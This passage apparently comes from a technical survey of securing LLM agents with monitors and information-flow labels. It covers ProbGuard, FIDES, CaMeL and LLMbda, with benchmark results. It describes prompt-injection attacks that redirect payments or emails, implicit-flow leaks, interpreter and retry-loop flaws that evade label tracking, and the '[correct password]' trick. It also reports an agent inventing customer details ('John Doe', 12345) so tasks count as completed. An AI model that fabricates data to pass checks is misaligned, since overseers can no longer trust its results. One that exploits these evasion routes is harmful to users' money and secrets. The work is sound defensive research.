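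The rule itself can also be wrong. One of the study's 15 policies is meant to require approval for deploying software, but its formula is "deploy, then eventually approve". By the definition above, a workflow that deploys first and gets approval afterwards satisfies it. If Rule 1 were written the same way, a check would accept the payments that the rule should prevent.

### Estimating the chance of a violation

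Probabilistic model checking asks how likely a violation is. It uses a Markov chain, a transition system with a probability on every transition. Suppose that from *received*, the assistant asks for approval with probability 0.98, pays at once with probability 0.01 and otherwise drops the invoice. After asking, it pays without waiting for an answer with probability 0.005. The probability that it pays an invoice without approval is then

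0.01 + 0.98 × 0.005 ≈ 0.015

Engineers may know such probabilities for a hand-built machine, but they have to estimate them for an agent. *ProbGuard* (2025) does this from sample runs. It describes each situation in a run using only the basic terms in the rule, such as whether anyone has approved the invoice, and counts how often one combination of these follows another. With enough runs, the estimates are close to the true probabilities at a chosen level of confidence. A monitor can then use these estimates during a new run to warn of a likely violation before it happens. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, ProbGuard reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% in tests with household agents, which still completed 80% of their tasks.

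The guarantee assumes that these simplified states form a Markov chain, in which the next step depends only on the current state. A language model's next step can depend on the whole history, much of which the simplified states leave out. Suppose the assistant immediately pays 10% of invoices marked "urgent" and never immediately pays others, and one invoice in ten is urgent. The estimate for *received* will be 1%, which is correct on average but ten times too low for urgent invoices, and an attacker who learns this can mark every invoice as urgent.

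We could add "urgent" to the state, but someone has to think of it first, and each added term multiplies the number of states and the runs needed to estimate their probabilities. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by considering only models that choose each action from the current state alone. This makes the Markov assumption true but excludes ordinary agents, whose prompts contain the history of the run.

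Estimated probabilities help with planning and early warnings, but they shouldn't replace the automaton for Rule 1, which blocks an unapproved payment no matter how unlikely it was.

### The cost to the task

We also need to know how many tasks an agent still completes when a monitor can refuse its calls. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a study in which a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The survey calls this effect of enforcement the "verifier tax" and attributes it to agents finding other unsafe routes when the system blocks the first.

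*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) supports a weaker conclusion. It tested two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench. In the protected version, the same model also served as planner and verifier. The verifier was a prompted language model, not a formal monitor, that read the policy and could reject a proposed call. After three rejections in one turn, the harness let the last proposal through, although this happened in fewer than 1.5% of the protected runs.

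| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The agents completed almost no tasks safely even without a verifier, so blocking can't have caused the low figures. If anything, safe completion was slightly higher with a verifier. The measurable drawback was that the versions with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

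The 94% comes from a single setting, GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks, and is hard to reconcile with the other results there. A separate audit found invented customer or order details in 93.7% of that model's retail runs, and nearly all of the tasks it completed involved a violation. The verifier must therefore have missed most of what the audit counted. In one run, a customer declined to give identifying details, and the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, even though there was no verifier to evade. The tool accepted this, and the task counted as completed.

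Sah and colleagues propose that code should check whether every identifier in a call appeared earlier in the run. This is another first-order rule about the past, G ∀x (use(x) → O seen(x)), and a monitor can enforce it without calling a language model.

The survey grades the certainty of the claim that enforcement reduces safe completion as "Very Low", its lowest grade, which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially. It gives this grade because the claim rests on one study, one benchmark and figures without confidence intervals. That caution is justified, and the claim may deserve even more doubt, because the table doesn't show a reduction at all.

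Agent-C's results on τ-bench are also evidence that blocking doesn't always prevent safe completion. With Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each completed more than 70% of tasks within the rules. These models are much stronger than the two that Sah and colleagues tested, and the studies defined violations differently, so the difference in results doesn't measure how much better Agent-C's method is. But strict enforcement can evidently leave most tasks achievable if the model can find a permitted way to do them.

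## What happens to secrecy and trust labels when data passes through a language model?

A monitor can check from tool calls alone whether a payment follows an approval. Checking whether a stranger's email influenced the payment also requires knowing where the call's contents came from, which security labels record. In ordinary code, a result takes only the labels of the variables used to compute it, regardless of what else is in memory.

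When a language model writes the amount in a payment call, every token it writes may depend on every token in the prompt, including those from a newsletter unrelated to the invoice. The harness therefore has to give the output the join of all the labels in the prompt, as the type checker did for a model call.

Suppose the office assistant's user writes, "Check my mail, then pay invoices 114 and 115. I have approved both." Payments require a trusted history.

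| Step | Label of the new text | Label of the history | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | (T, L) | (T, L) | |
| Read the invoice register | (T, H) | (T, H) | |
| Read an email from a stranger | (U, H) | (U, H) | |
| Pay invoice 114 | (U, H) | (U, H) | refused |
| Pay invoice 115 | (U, H) | (U, H) | refused |

Even a harmless newsletter would block the payment, because an email's label depends on who could have written it, not on what it says. The history only grows, so its label never falls, and every later payment in the run is refused too. Replacing the history with a summary doesn't help, because a summary the model computes from the same text gets the same label. If the assistant had paid first and read the email afterwards, both payments would have gone through. Security researchers call this gradual rise of labels *label creep*.

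### The labelled loop in FIDES

Costa and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, built FIDES, which adds labels to the agent loop and checks them before every tool call. In its basic form it works like this:

1. The standing instructions and the user's message start with the label (T, L).
2. The harness stores the history together with the join of the labels of all its messages.
3. The model's output takes the label of the history. If the output is a tool call, the choice of tool and every argument take that label too.
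4. The harness compares these labels with the tool's policy and refuses the call if they don't comply. The model then receives a message about the refusal and can try something else.
5. The tool's result takes the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and all stored data that the tool may read. Anything the tool may write to takes the same label.

Because of step 5, an agent can't launder a stranger's text by saving it to a file and reading it back.

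FIDES builds its policies from two basic ones. The *trusted action* policy allows a call only if both the choice of tool and its arguments have the integrity label T. The *permitted readers* policy applies to calls that send data out, and requires that every recipient be allowed to read the data. If only Ann and Bob may read a note, the assistant may send it to Bob but not to Dev.

Payments need the trusted action policy. For email, a developer can require both the trusted action and permitted readers policies or accept either. The permitted readers policy alone doesn't stop an attacker from triggering an email, but it limits the damage because the data can reach only people already allowed to read it. The trusted action policy alone lets the assistant send a secret to an outsider if no untrusted text influenced the decision. The assumption is that the user then wanted it sent. Costa and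 colleagues accepted either policy for email and most messaging tools in their tests.

Both policies check only labels, so an attacker gains nothing by wording a planted instruction more cleverly. But they depend on the labels being correct, the tools behaving as described, and the user being honest.

### Explicit secrecy

The secrecy property that Costa and colleagues claim for this loop is called explicit secrecy. They define it for a deterministic model, which always gives the same output for the same prompt. Let a datastore d hold everything the tools can read or write, and write d₁ =_L d₂ if two datastores agree on every public entry. A run that starts from d₁ carries out a sequence of tool calls. Let g be the combined effect of those calls, as a function that we can also apply to other datastores. Explicit secrecy requires, for every such run and every d₂,

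d₁ =_L d₂ ⇒ g(d₁) =_L g(d₂)

Suppose one of the calls copies a private file to a public page. If we apply the same calls to a datastore with a different private file, the resulting public page will differ, which violates the property.

Suppose the assistant reads the calendar and then opens web page A if there is an interview and page B if there isn't. Each visit adds one to that page's public counter. For a run with an interview, g adds one to page A's counter regardless of what the calendar contains, so explicit secrecy holds. Anyone who watches the counters still learns about the interview, because explicit secrecy covers what Denning called explicit flow but not implicit flow.

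Taken literally, the formula also misses one kind of copying. The function g contains the arguments the model chose as fixed text. If the model reads a private note and copies it into a public message, g writes the same words whichever datastore we apply it to, so the formula holds. The labelled loop would still block this message under the permitted readers policy, because its text has the label H, so the loop is stricter here than the formula. Costa and colleagues state that the loop enforces explicit secrecy but don't write out a proof. A useful proof would need a definition of explicit secrecy that treats text in the history as data.

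### Would noninterference forbid too much?

Noninterference would also cover implicit flow, but Costa and colleagues reject it as too restrictive. It would in effect ban every call with publicly visible effects after any call that may have read a secret.

In the oracle model, once the calendar is in the prompt, some function o makes the next public call exactly when there is an interview. The harness can't rule out that the real model behaves like this function. Inspecting the call's contents doesn't help, because the call itself reveals whether there is an interview. A type checker for ordinary code can lower the program-counter label again after a conditional, but the agent loop has no point where the label can be lowered, because the model chooses every later step from a history that includes the calendar.

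This argument is correct for an agent that puts secrets into its prompt, but not for every agent that reads secrets. If the harness keeps the calendar out of the prompt, two runs that differ only in the calendar give the model identical prompts. The same o then makes the same next call, so a public call reveals nothing about the calendar. The harness must hide the whole result, because a list of three hidden entries still shows that there are three.

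Noninterference therefore allows public actions after a secret read, as long as the secret doesn't influence them. This is still too strict for the assistant's calendar, so Rule 2 makes an exception for the free slots.

Attackers can exploit implicit flow in practice. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who gives an agent a mixture of real and invented private records and asks it to clean them up. The agent writes nothing secret, but the attacker can tell which records are real because the agent refuses to delete them. On an agent connected to live Gmail and Notion services, the attack had a leak rate of 34.7% when the defence was a model asked to judge each disclosure. The rate was zero with FlowSeal, which labels private records by origin and checks every write from outside the agent's prompt. FlowSeal still relies on a separate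 model call to decide whether a proposed output reveals a protected record. Across all the study's tests, it leaked between 0 and 3.3% of the private items.

### Keeping text out of the prompt

Most repairs for label creep keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the tool calls. FIDES does this with variables. If a tool result has a higher label than the history, the harness stores the result in memory and shows the model only a name, such as `#mail_0.body#`, so the history keeps its old label. When the model uses the name in a later call, the harness inserts the contents with their own label.

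The user might ask the assistant to forward the newest email to Ann. The model reads the mailbox, sees a variable name in place of the email's text, and requests `send_message(to=Ann, body=#mail_0.body#)`. Trusted text alone determines the tool and the recipient, while the body remains untrusted. A policy can accept this combination, but the basic loop can't express it because it gives every argument the label of the history.

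Hiding applies to individual fields, so the model could still see an email's sender if the mail server has authenticated the address. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues created variables only for untrusted data. They left secret but trusted data in the prompt and relied on the policies to stop leaks.

Storing text in a variable isn't enough when a model has to read it, for example to summarise an email. FIDES therefore offers a second, *quarantined* language model with no tools, an arrangement that Simon Willison proposed in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern. The planning model sends it a question and the names of some variables, and the answer goes into a new variable whose label is the join of those variables' labels. An instruction hidden in the email can still spoil the summary, for example by making it empty, but it can't choose a tool or a recipient because the planning model never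 sees the summary.

Sometimes the planning model has to learn something about the hidden text before it can continue. FIDES can then restrict the quarantined model's answer to a type, such as yes or no, by allowing it to generate only tokens that fit. This limits how much can get through:

| What the planning model sees | Information about the hidden text |
|---|---|
| the name of a variable | 0 bits |
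| yes or no | at most 1 bit |
| one of k options | at most log₂ k bits, or 3 bits for 8 options |
| free text of n tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | at most about 16.6n bits |

The type becomes part of the label, and a policy may then accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer where it would refuse untrusted text. But joining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, so twenty answers get the same label as one, even though twenty are enough to convey any six-digit code. A developer who wants to protect secrets this way also has to limit the number of questions.

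Even a one-bit answer can let an attacker trigger a payment. If the assistant asks the quarantined model, "Does this email approve invoice 114?", a supplier who wrote the email controls the answer. The supplier can't redirect the money to a different account but can get the invoice paid. A typed answer is therefore safe to treat as trusted only if the user would accept whichever option an attacker chose.

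### Which tasks each repair rescues

Costa and colleagues sort tasks by whether the right actions depend on data that the agent has yet to read. Let D be the set of possible datastores, and let solutions(d) be the set of sequences of tool calls, each with a final reply, that solve the task when the datastore is d. A task is *data-independent* if

⋂ solutions(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D

A task is *data-dependent* if no single sequence of actions works for every datastore. An action that refers to a variable by name counts as the same action whatever the variable contains.

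| Task | Type | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Forward the newest email to Ann | data-independent | variables |
| Send Ann a summary of the newest email | data-independent | variables and a quarantined model |
| If the newest email asks for a meeting, put it in the calendar | data-dependent | also a yes-or-no answer |
| Do everything on the to-do list in the newest email | data-dependent | free text in the prompt, or a person's help |

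In the calendar task, the quarantined model first reports whether there is a request. If there is, it extracts the details into a variable, and the planning model passes that variable to the calendar tool without seeing its contents. This doesn't work for the to-do list, because nobody knows beforehand what actions the list will require. CaMeL, which has a model write the whole plan as a program before any data arrives, can't handle such tasks either.

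The proportion of data-dependent tasks varies a lot between applications. In AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks, they make up 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks.

### Results on AgentDojo

The study of FIDES, from 2025, used GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o1. This table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when nobody attacked it:

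| Model and agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o, basic labelled loop | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| o1, no checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| o1, basic labelled loop | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| o1, FIDES | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

Label creep causes most of the losses in the basic loop. FIDES recovers some of them, and recovers more with o1, which used variables better than GPT-4o did. The travel tasks are an exception because many of their tools are allowed to run on untrusted text, so hiding that text only makes the tasks harder. The tests used a version of FIDES that didn't restrict answers to a type, so they didn't measure how well typed answers work.

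When Costa and colleagues attacked the GPT-4o agents, 152 injections succeeded against the basic agent, which had no checks. Adding variables and a quarantined model, but no policy checks, reduced this to 21, because the model could still reveal a variable's contents and continue. With policy checks, no injections succeeded. The count excludes attacks that only changed the wording of a reply, such as by adding a planted travel recommendation.

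The zero result depends on how the labels were assigned. A field was marked untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could come through a wrongly trusted field. The result shows that the harness and policies worked as designed, but an office would have to label its own data without knowing which fields future attacks will use.

A trusted label also doesn't make an action correct. In one banking task, the agent was supposed to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The relevant description was untrusted and hidden in a variable. Without reading it, the agent decided that a large amount was suspicious and changed the password. This complied with the policy and counted as a success.

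Newer results come from Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. They point out that earlier comparisons were unfair to labels. Many deployed agents ask a person before every consequential action, yet studies compared agents that had to manage without any approvals to unprotected agents that never had to ask. Their own agent, Prudentia, extends FIDES by telling the model about the labels and policies. It also makes the model plan before it reveals a variable. These are the results with GPT-5:

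| Agent | Tasks completed without approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential call | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic labelled loop | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Without any human help, Prudentia completed about as many tasks as the basic agent did with unlimited approvals. The gain depends on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed 42.5% of tasks without approvals, compared with 50.3% for FIDES. Prudentia also costs more, averaging 3.9 cents on the office tasks with GPT-4o, compared with 1.7 cents for FIDES and 1.0 cents for the basic labelled loop.

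Prudentia needs fewer approvals partly because it can ask the user to *endorse* data, which changes the data's label from untrusted to trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten individual calls. But the user must then notice any planted instruction in the email, which is probably harder than noticing a strange payment request. The experiments don't test this, because Kolluri and colleagues assume people approve every harmless request and stop every malicious one.

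In *APPA* (2026), a refused call instead triggers an automatic search for a permitted way to continue, using policy changes that developers registered in advance.

### Estimating which inputs mattered

The join rule assumes that every input influenced the output. If we could measure which inputs did, we could drop the labels of the others. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied model calls in 2,103 families of open-source repositories and found that 12 to 14% of the inputs that programs insert into their prompts don't reach the output, so the join rule is right about most inputs to these calls. An agent's long history probably contains more irrelevant text, so more labels could be dropped there.

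*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which searches the log of a finished run for the influence of untrusted text. For each sensitive call, it compares the arguments with earlier untrusted text, first for identical or overlapping words and then for similar meaning. If it finds no match, it replaces the untrusted text with something neutral and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call. It also stores labels with the agent's long-term memory so it can trace text across sessions.

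Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios of their own, half of which contained a flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive call. NeuroTaint missed 13 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. Their FIDES baseline missed 92 and raised 106 false alarms. This is weak evidence against FIDES, because the baseline reported nothing on four of the 20 agent frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its misses. A harness that gives every output the join of all labels in the prompt can't miss a flow within a session, although it would raise many false alarms.

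Other methods measure influence inside the model, for instance by how much a small change in an input would change the probability p of the output. This measure fails when the model is confident. Suppose the model chooses between "pay" and "wait", and z is the difference between their scores. Then

p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and d(ln p)/dz = 1 − p

If an email raises the model's probability of paying to 99.9%, the sensitivity is only 0.001, even though the email determined the outcome. Removing an input and rerunning the model avoids this problem but fails when two emails contain the same instruction. Removing either one leaves the output unchanged, so neither appears to have had any influence.

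Xu and colleagues use attention instead. They give a computer-checked proof that a small change in one part of the prompt can affect a transformer's output only through later positions' attention to that part. If later positions don't attend to it at all, no information flows from it, at least for small changes. In practice every input receives a little attention, and they also prove that weak attention doesn't rule out a flow. Their tool, Sightline, therefore learns from labelled examples which attention patterns indicate real use, and sets a threshold so that it misses at most a chosen share of the true flows on average. With the share set at 1%, it missed about 1% and removed between 43.9 and 65.6% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. When they used it to control an agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels and let no attack through.

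The 1% limit holds if new calls come from the same distribution as the examples. An attacker breaks this condition by searching for an email that influences the agent but receives an unusual pattern of attention. An average error rate of 1% still leaves errors for the attacker to look for.

Even a perfect measurement of what happened in one run would not be enough for secrecy. In Denning's example of implicit flow, `if a = 0 then b := 0`, a tracker that follows only the lines that run finds no flow when a is 1, although the unchanged b reveals that a isn't zero. The same problem arises if the assistant pays unless a private email tells it to stop. When there is no such email, removing the other emails changes nothing, but the payment reveals that nobody objected. Measured influence is good evidence for deciding which runs to review, but it doesn't justify a lower label, because the label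 has to hold for other possible inputs too.

*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that looks for a part of the prompt that has a lower label and makes the original answer almost as likely. If it finds one, it discards the original answer, runs the model again on that part alone and returns the new answer with the lower label. A wrong estimate of that likelihood can make the answer worse, but the new answer can't contain anything from the documents left out.

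Tests of the method used Llama-2 models of 7 and 70 billion parameters. On 64 questions, each with 14 short documents and therefore 2¹⁴ possible subsets, the method found exactly the right labels 85.9% of the time with either model. It did worse on news articles. In 647 cases where a lower label was possible, it found that label 56.7% of the time with the smaller model and 39.3% with the larger one. Among the cases where it lowered a label, it dropped one that the answer needed 22.7% of the time with the smaller model and 18.6% with the larger one. A third test, on 40 conversations with a tool-using assistant, was too small to establish an error rate.

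The choice of which part to keep still depends on the whole prompt. A stranger can block a payment by writing an email that seems essential to the answer, because the answer then stays untrusted. If the prompt contains secret documents, anyone who can see whether the assistant was able to send a public reply learns whether it could answer without them. With only two labels, this implicit flow carries at most one bit per answer.

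## Can secrecy be proved for an agent that writes its own code?

FIDES attaches labels to a loop whose structure never changes. Other agents write and run a new program for every request, so the developer has no program text to analyse in advance. A secrecy proof is still possible if it is about the programming language itself, because it then covers every program a model could write in that language.

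### How CaMeL runs a generated program

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented the best-known agent of this kind, CaMeL, in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, illustrates it with a user who wants to remind Bob of a meeting and says that Bob's address is in the latest email. A privileged model sees only this request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

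```
mail = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", mail)
send_email(to=address, body="Remember our meeting tomorrow")
```

CaMeL's own interpreter then executes the program. It tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, so `address` inherits the untrusted source of `mail`. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the tags. If the user doesn't already trust the address, the interpreter can request approval before sending.

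Separating the two models prevents an instruction planted in the email from adding a step to the program. The instruction can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address as Bob's, but the policy check stops this attack.

Debenedetti and colleagues did not prove that their interpreter tracks every information flow, and they called formalisation a crucial direction for further work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) proposed a machine-checked proof of noninterference, and the interpreter's details show why one was needed.

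### The branch not taken

Suppose the account balance in this program is secret and everything else is public:

```
1  tmp := true
2  rich := true
3  if balance > limit then tmp := false
4  if tmp then rich := false
5  if rich then email(stranger, "rich")
```

A dynamic tracker raises a variable's label when the program assigns to it inside a branch that depends on a secret.

| Line | Balance above the limit | Balance below the limit |
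|---|---|---|
| 3 | assigns: tmp is false and secret | skips: tmp is true and public |
| 4 | skips: rich is true and public | assigns: rich is false and public |
| 5 | sends the email | sends nothing |

The stranger receives an email exactly when the balance is above the limit, yet `rich` is public in both runs. In the first run, the secret keeps line 4 from changing `rich`, but the tracker misses this because no assignment is executed. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found this gap in CaMeL's interpreter. They trace the example, which Denning rewrote as conventional code, to a 1974 paper by Fenton.

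One remedy is to analyze the program's text, as type checkers for secrecy do, and take account of the assignments in both branches. This is possible for CaMeL because the whole program exists before it runs, though each new program needs its own check. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) already checks programs in advance, but for rules about the order of steps and the source of a tool's arguments, not for noninterference. It translates the program into a transition system in which a loop may run any number of times. A model checker then looks for a path that breaks a rule, for example by paying a recipient taken from untrusted text. If it finds one, the privileged model has to repair the program before any tool runs.

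Another remedy, the *no-sensitive-upgrade* rule, is applied while the program runs. The rule, which *Generalizing Permissive-Upgrade in Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (2015) credits to Zdancewic, stops a program that is about to assign to a public variable inside a secret branch. The program above stops at line 3 if the balance is high and finishes if it is low, but it sends no email in either case. *Efficient purely-dynamic information flow analysis* (Austin and Flanagan, 2009) showed that such a check guarantees noninterference without any analysis of the program's text. Someone who can tell whether the program finished still learns one bit about the balance.

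The rule also stops harmless programs, such as one that never uses `tmp` again. *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (Austin and Flanagan, 2009) therefore tracks "partially leaked" variables, whose label would be public in some other run. The program may continue after line 3 and must stop only if it branches on such a variable, as it does at line 4. A programmer can also mark a variable as secret before the branch, whether or not the program takes that branch, as *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (2019) describes. If both `tmp` and `rich` are secret from the start, a policy can refuse the email at line 5.

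Garby and colleagues found another leak just outside CaMeL's interpreter. When a program fails, CaMeL generates a new one and tries again, but the retry loop is ordinary Python without labels. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, such as whether a balance is above a certain limit. Repeated attempts with different limits can reveal the whole balance.

### A language with labels throughout

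Garby and colleagues' LLMbda extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language of functions, with operations on a conversation with a language model. They designed it so that the retry loop, the prompts and the generated code can all be inside the labelled language.

| Expression | Effect |
|---|---|
| @e | sends the value of e to the model, parses the reply as an expression and evaluates it |
| fork e | evaluates e, then restores the earlier conversation |
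| clear | empties the conversation |
| l : e | adds the label l to the value of e |
| assert l e | stops the run unless the label of e's value is at or below l |

In the simplest version, a label is a set that may contain U for untrusted and S for secret. The join of two labels is their union, and one label is at or below another if it is a subset of that label. A value with the empty label is trusted and public.

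As in FIDES, a conversation's label is the join of its messages' labels. A reply to @ may be a number, a list or a whole program, and the interpreter evaluates it with the program-counter label set to the conversation's label. If the model has read a stranger's email, the interpreter therefore treats everything the model's code computes as untrusted, without needing to inspect that code.

The no-sensitive-upgrade rule also applies to conversations. Suppose a program tells the model to remember that x is false, then, only if a secret is true, tells it to set x to true, and finally asks for x. The interpreter stops the run at the second message, because the conversation is public and whether the message is sent depends on the secret.

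Here is a short LLMbda program for the meeting reminder:

```
1  let mail = ["U"]:"See you at three. Bob, bob@example.com" in
2  let r = fork (let _ = clear in @("Return the sender's address as a string: " + mail)) in
3  let body = "Reminder: we meet at three." in
4  let _ = assert ["S"] body in
5  {to: r.[1], body: body}
```

Line 1 marks the email as untrusted. In line 2, `fork` saves the main conversation and `clear` starts an empty one. The prompt contains the email, so the new conversation and the model's reply both get the label {U}. When `fork` ends, the main conversation returns with its old label, so the program can keep using it without label creep. CaMeL and FIDES have a built-in quarantined model, whereas LLMbda programmers can create one with `fork`, `clear` and `@`.

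Line 4 accepts `body` because the empty label is a subset of {S}. If line 3 had copied a sentence from the email, `body` would have the label {U}, and the run would stop. Line 5 returns a message with trusted text and an untrusted address (the reply is a list whose second item is the parsed value). This policy lets an attacker change who gets the reminder, but not its text. CaMeL's rule about known recipients is stricter, and a developer could add it with another `assert`.

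Garby and colleagues ran a similar task with GPT-4o in a single conversation, without a quarantined model. They planted a postscript with instructions to send a cancellation instead of a reminder, and the agent sent the cancellation. With a generated program like the one above, the agent sent the reminder despite the postscript.

### The theorem

LLMbda's main theorem is called *termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference*. Take an observer who can see only values with a label at or below m. Two starting points look alike to this observer if their programs and conversations agree on everything the observer can see, which we write as e₁ ∼ₘ e₂. Let μ₁(q) and μ₂(q) be the probabilities that the two runs finish with a result that looks like q. Then

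e₁ ∼ₘ e₂ ⇒ there is a function ω such that, for every q, μ₁(q) ≤ ω(q) and μ₂(q) ≤ ω(q), and Σ ω(q) ≤ 1

Setting m to {U} gives secrecy, because the observer can then see everything except secrets. Setting m to {S} gives integrity, because the two starting points may then differ only in untrusted data, and that data can't affect the trusted part of the result.

The theorem is probabilistic because a language model samples its replies. Two runs of the office assistant with the same calendar may propose different days, so a difference between two runs doesn't prove a leak. The theorem instead compares the probabilities of all visible results.

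It is termination-insensitive because the interpreter enforces secrecy partly by stopping runs, and whether it stops can depend on a secret. If both runs always finish, the probabilities in each add up to 1, and the formula forces μ₁ and μ₂ to be equal. Otherwise they may differ a little:

| | Tuesday | Thursday | Doesn't finish | Allowed together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interview | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | |
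| Interview | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | yes, with ω = (0.6, 0.4) |
| Interview | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | no, ω would add up to 1.5 |

In general, the statistical distance between the two distributions, ½ Σ |μ₁(q) − μ₂(q)|, is at most the average of their probabilities of not finishing. In the allowed case, both numbers are 0.1.

Garby and colleagues tried a simpler definition, which requires equal probabilities among the runs that finish, and found that it was wrong. Suppose the assistant picks Tuesday or Thursday with equal probability, and the interpreter stops the run whenever the assistant has picked Tuesday and there is an interview. Among the runs that finish, Thursday then has probability 1 with an interview and ½ without one. Under the simpler definition this is a leak, but the secret changed only whether a run finished, which the theorem's formula allows.

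### Why the theorem covers programs nobody has written

The interpreter follows a fixed set of evaluation rules, with at least one for each kind of expression. A generated program uses the same kinds of expression as a hand-written one, so a proof that covers every rule applies to both.

For a chosen observer, the proof compares the real interpreter with an imaginary one that skips secret work. As soon as a label rises above m, the imaginary interpreter abandons that part of the computation and returns an empty value. Garby and colleagues wrote 76 rules for it and proved three facts:

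- Every visible result is at least as probable under the skipping rules as under the real ones.
- Two starting points that look alike have exactly the same probabilities under the skipping rules.
- Those probabilities add up to at most 1.

The probabilities under the skipping rules therefore provide the ω that the theorem requires. The proof holds for any probabilities a language model might assign to its replies and assumes nothing about how the parser turns those replies into code. Like a proof in the oracle model, it covers every language model.

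Rice's theorem is no obstacle here either, because the interpreter checks programs as they run, rather than in advance, and stops a run just before it would break a labelling rule. A run may therefore stop halfway through a task, a drawback that the Haskell type checker of Zhou and colleagues avoids.

Garby and colleagues checked the proofs with the proof assistant Lean and also wrote the interpreter in Lean, so the theorems are about the same program that calls the language model. In CaMeL, by contrast, only the Python code fully describes the labelling rules. Another flaw in that code made untrusted values count as trusted once a program inserted them into a piece of text.

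### Endorsement

Strict noninterference for untrusted data would stop the office assistant from doing its job. As Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, points out, a useful agent pays the amount that an invoice states, even though an attacker may have written the invoice. LLMbda's answer is the expression `endorse t v`, which returns the value v with the integrity of a target label t. With ⊕ for the join, its label is

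integrity(result) = integrity(pc) ⊕ integrity(t)
secrecy(result) = secrecy(pc) ⊕ secrecy(v)

where pc is the program-counter label. If t is the empty label, an untrusted account number becomes trusted. A secret password stays secret, because the second line ignores t. Inside code that a model wrote after reading a stranger's email, pc is untrusted, so `endorse` has no effect on trust there.

Endorsement weakens the integrity guarantee by design, since attackers can now influence values that count as trusted. The *insulated* version of the theorem establishes that endorsement does not weaken secrecy. The noninterference formula still holds for every observer who can see both trusted and untrusted values, whatever the program endorses and whatever attackers write. A developer could instead swap the two kinds of label to get a declassification operation that weakens secrecy and leaves integrity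 intact.

A chain of endorsements is more dangerous than a single one. If a program endorses an email and then asks a model to write code based on it, the code runs as trusted, and any endorsements in that code take effect. Garby and colleagues suggest adding a third mark, E, to every endorsed value and refusing to endorse a value that already has it. They also describe a version that endorses only values from a fixed list, like the typed answers in FIDES. They haven't yet proved formal guarantees for either restriction, and a fixed list can't include account numbers that nobody knows in advance.

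As with FIDES, even a yes-or-no answer can be enough for an attack. Dongol replayed recorded answers from Tensor Trust, a game in which players protect an account with a prompt containing a secret access code. A language model decides whether a visitor has entered the right code. The input "[correct password]" opened 43 accounts with 36 different codes. Dongol selected these accounts because the attack worked on them, so they don't show how often it works. The remedy is to compare the codes with ordinary software instead of the model.

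### Results on banking tasks

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in LLMbda and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Unlike CaMeL's retry loop, Randori's tracks labels. If a program fails on real data, the error message may be untrusted, and a new program based on it would be untrusted too. Randori therefore tests its code on invented data first, where payments have no effect and every file contains the same placeholder text. Once the code works, the model writes a final version, including any endorsements, before the agent reads any real data. The agent can run that version only once.

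The benchmark combines 16 tasks with 9 attacks. The study ran each combination three times with GPT-5.2, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-plus and Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5, which makes 1,296 attacked runs. This table gives the percentage of tasks completed with two of the models:

| Agent | GPT-5.2, no attack | GPT-5.2, attacked | MiMo, no attack | MiMo, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 75.0 | 65.0 | 64.6 | 59.5 |
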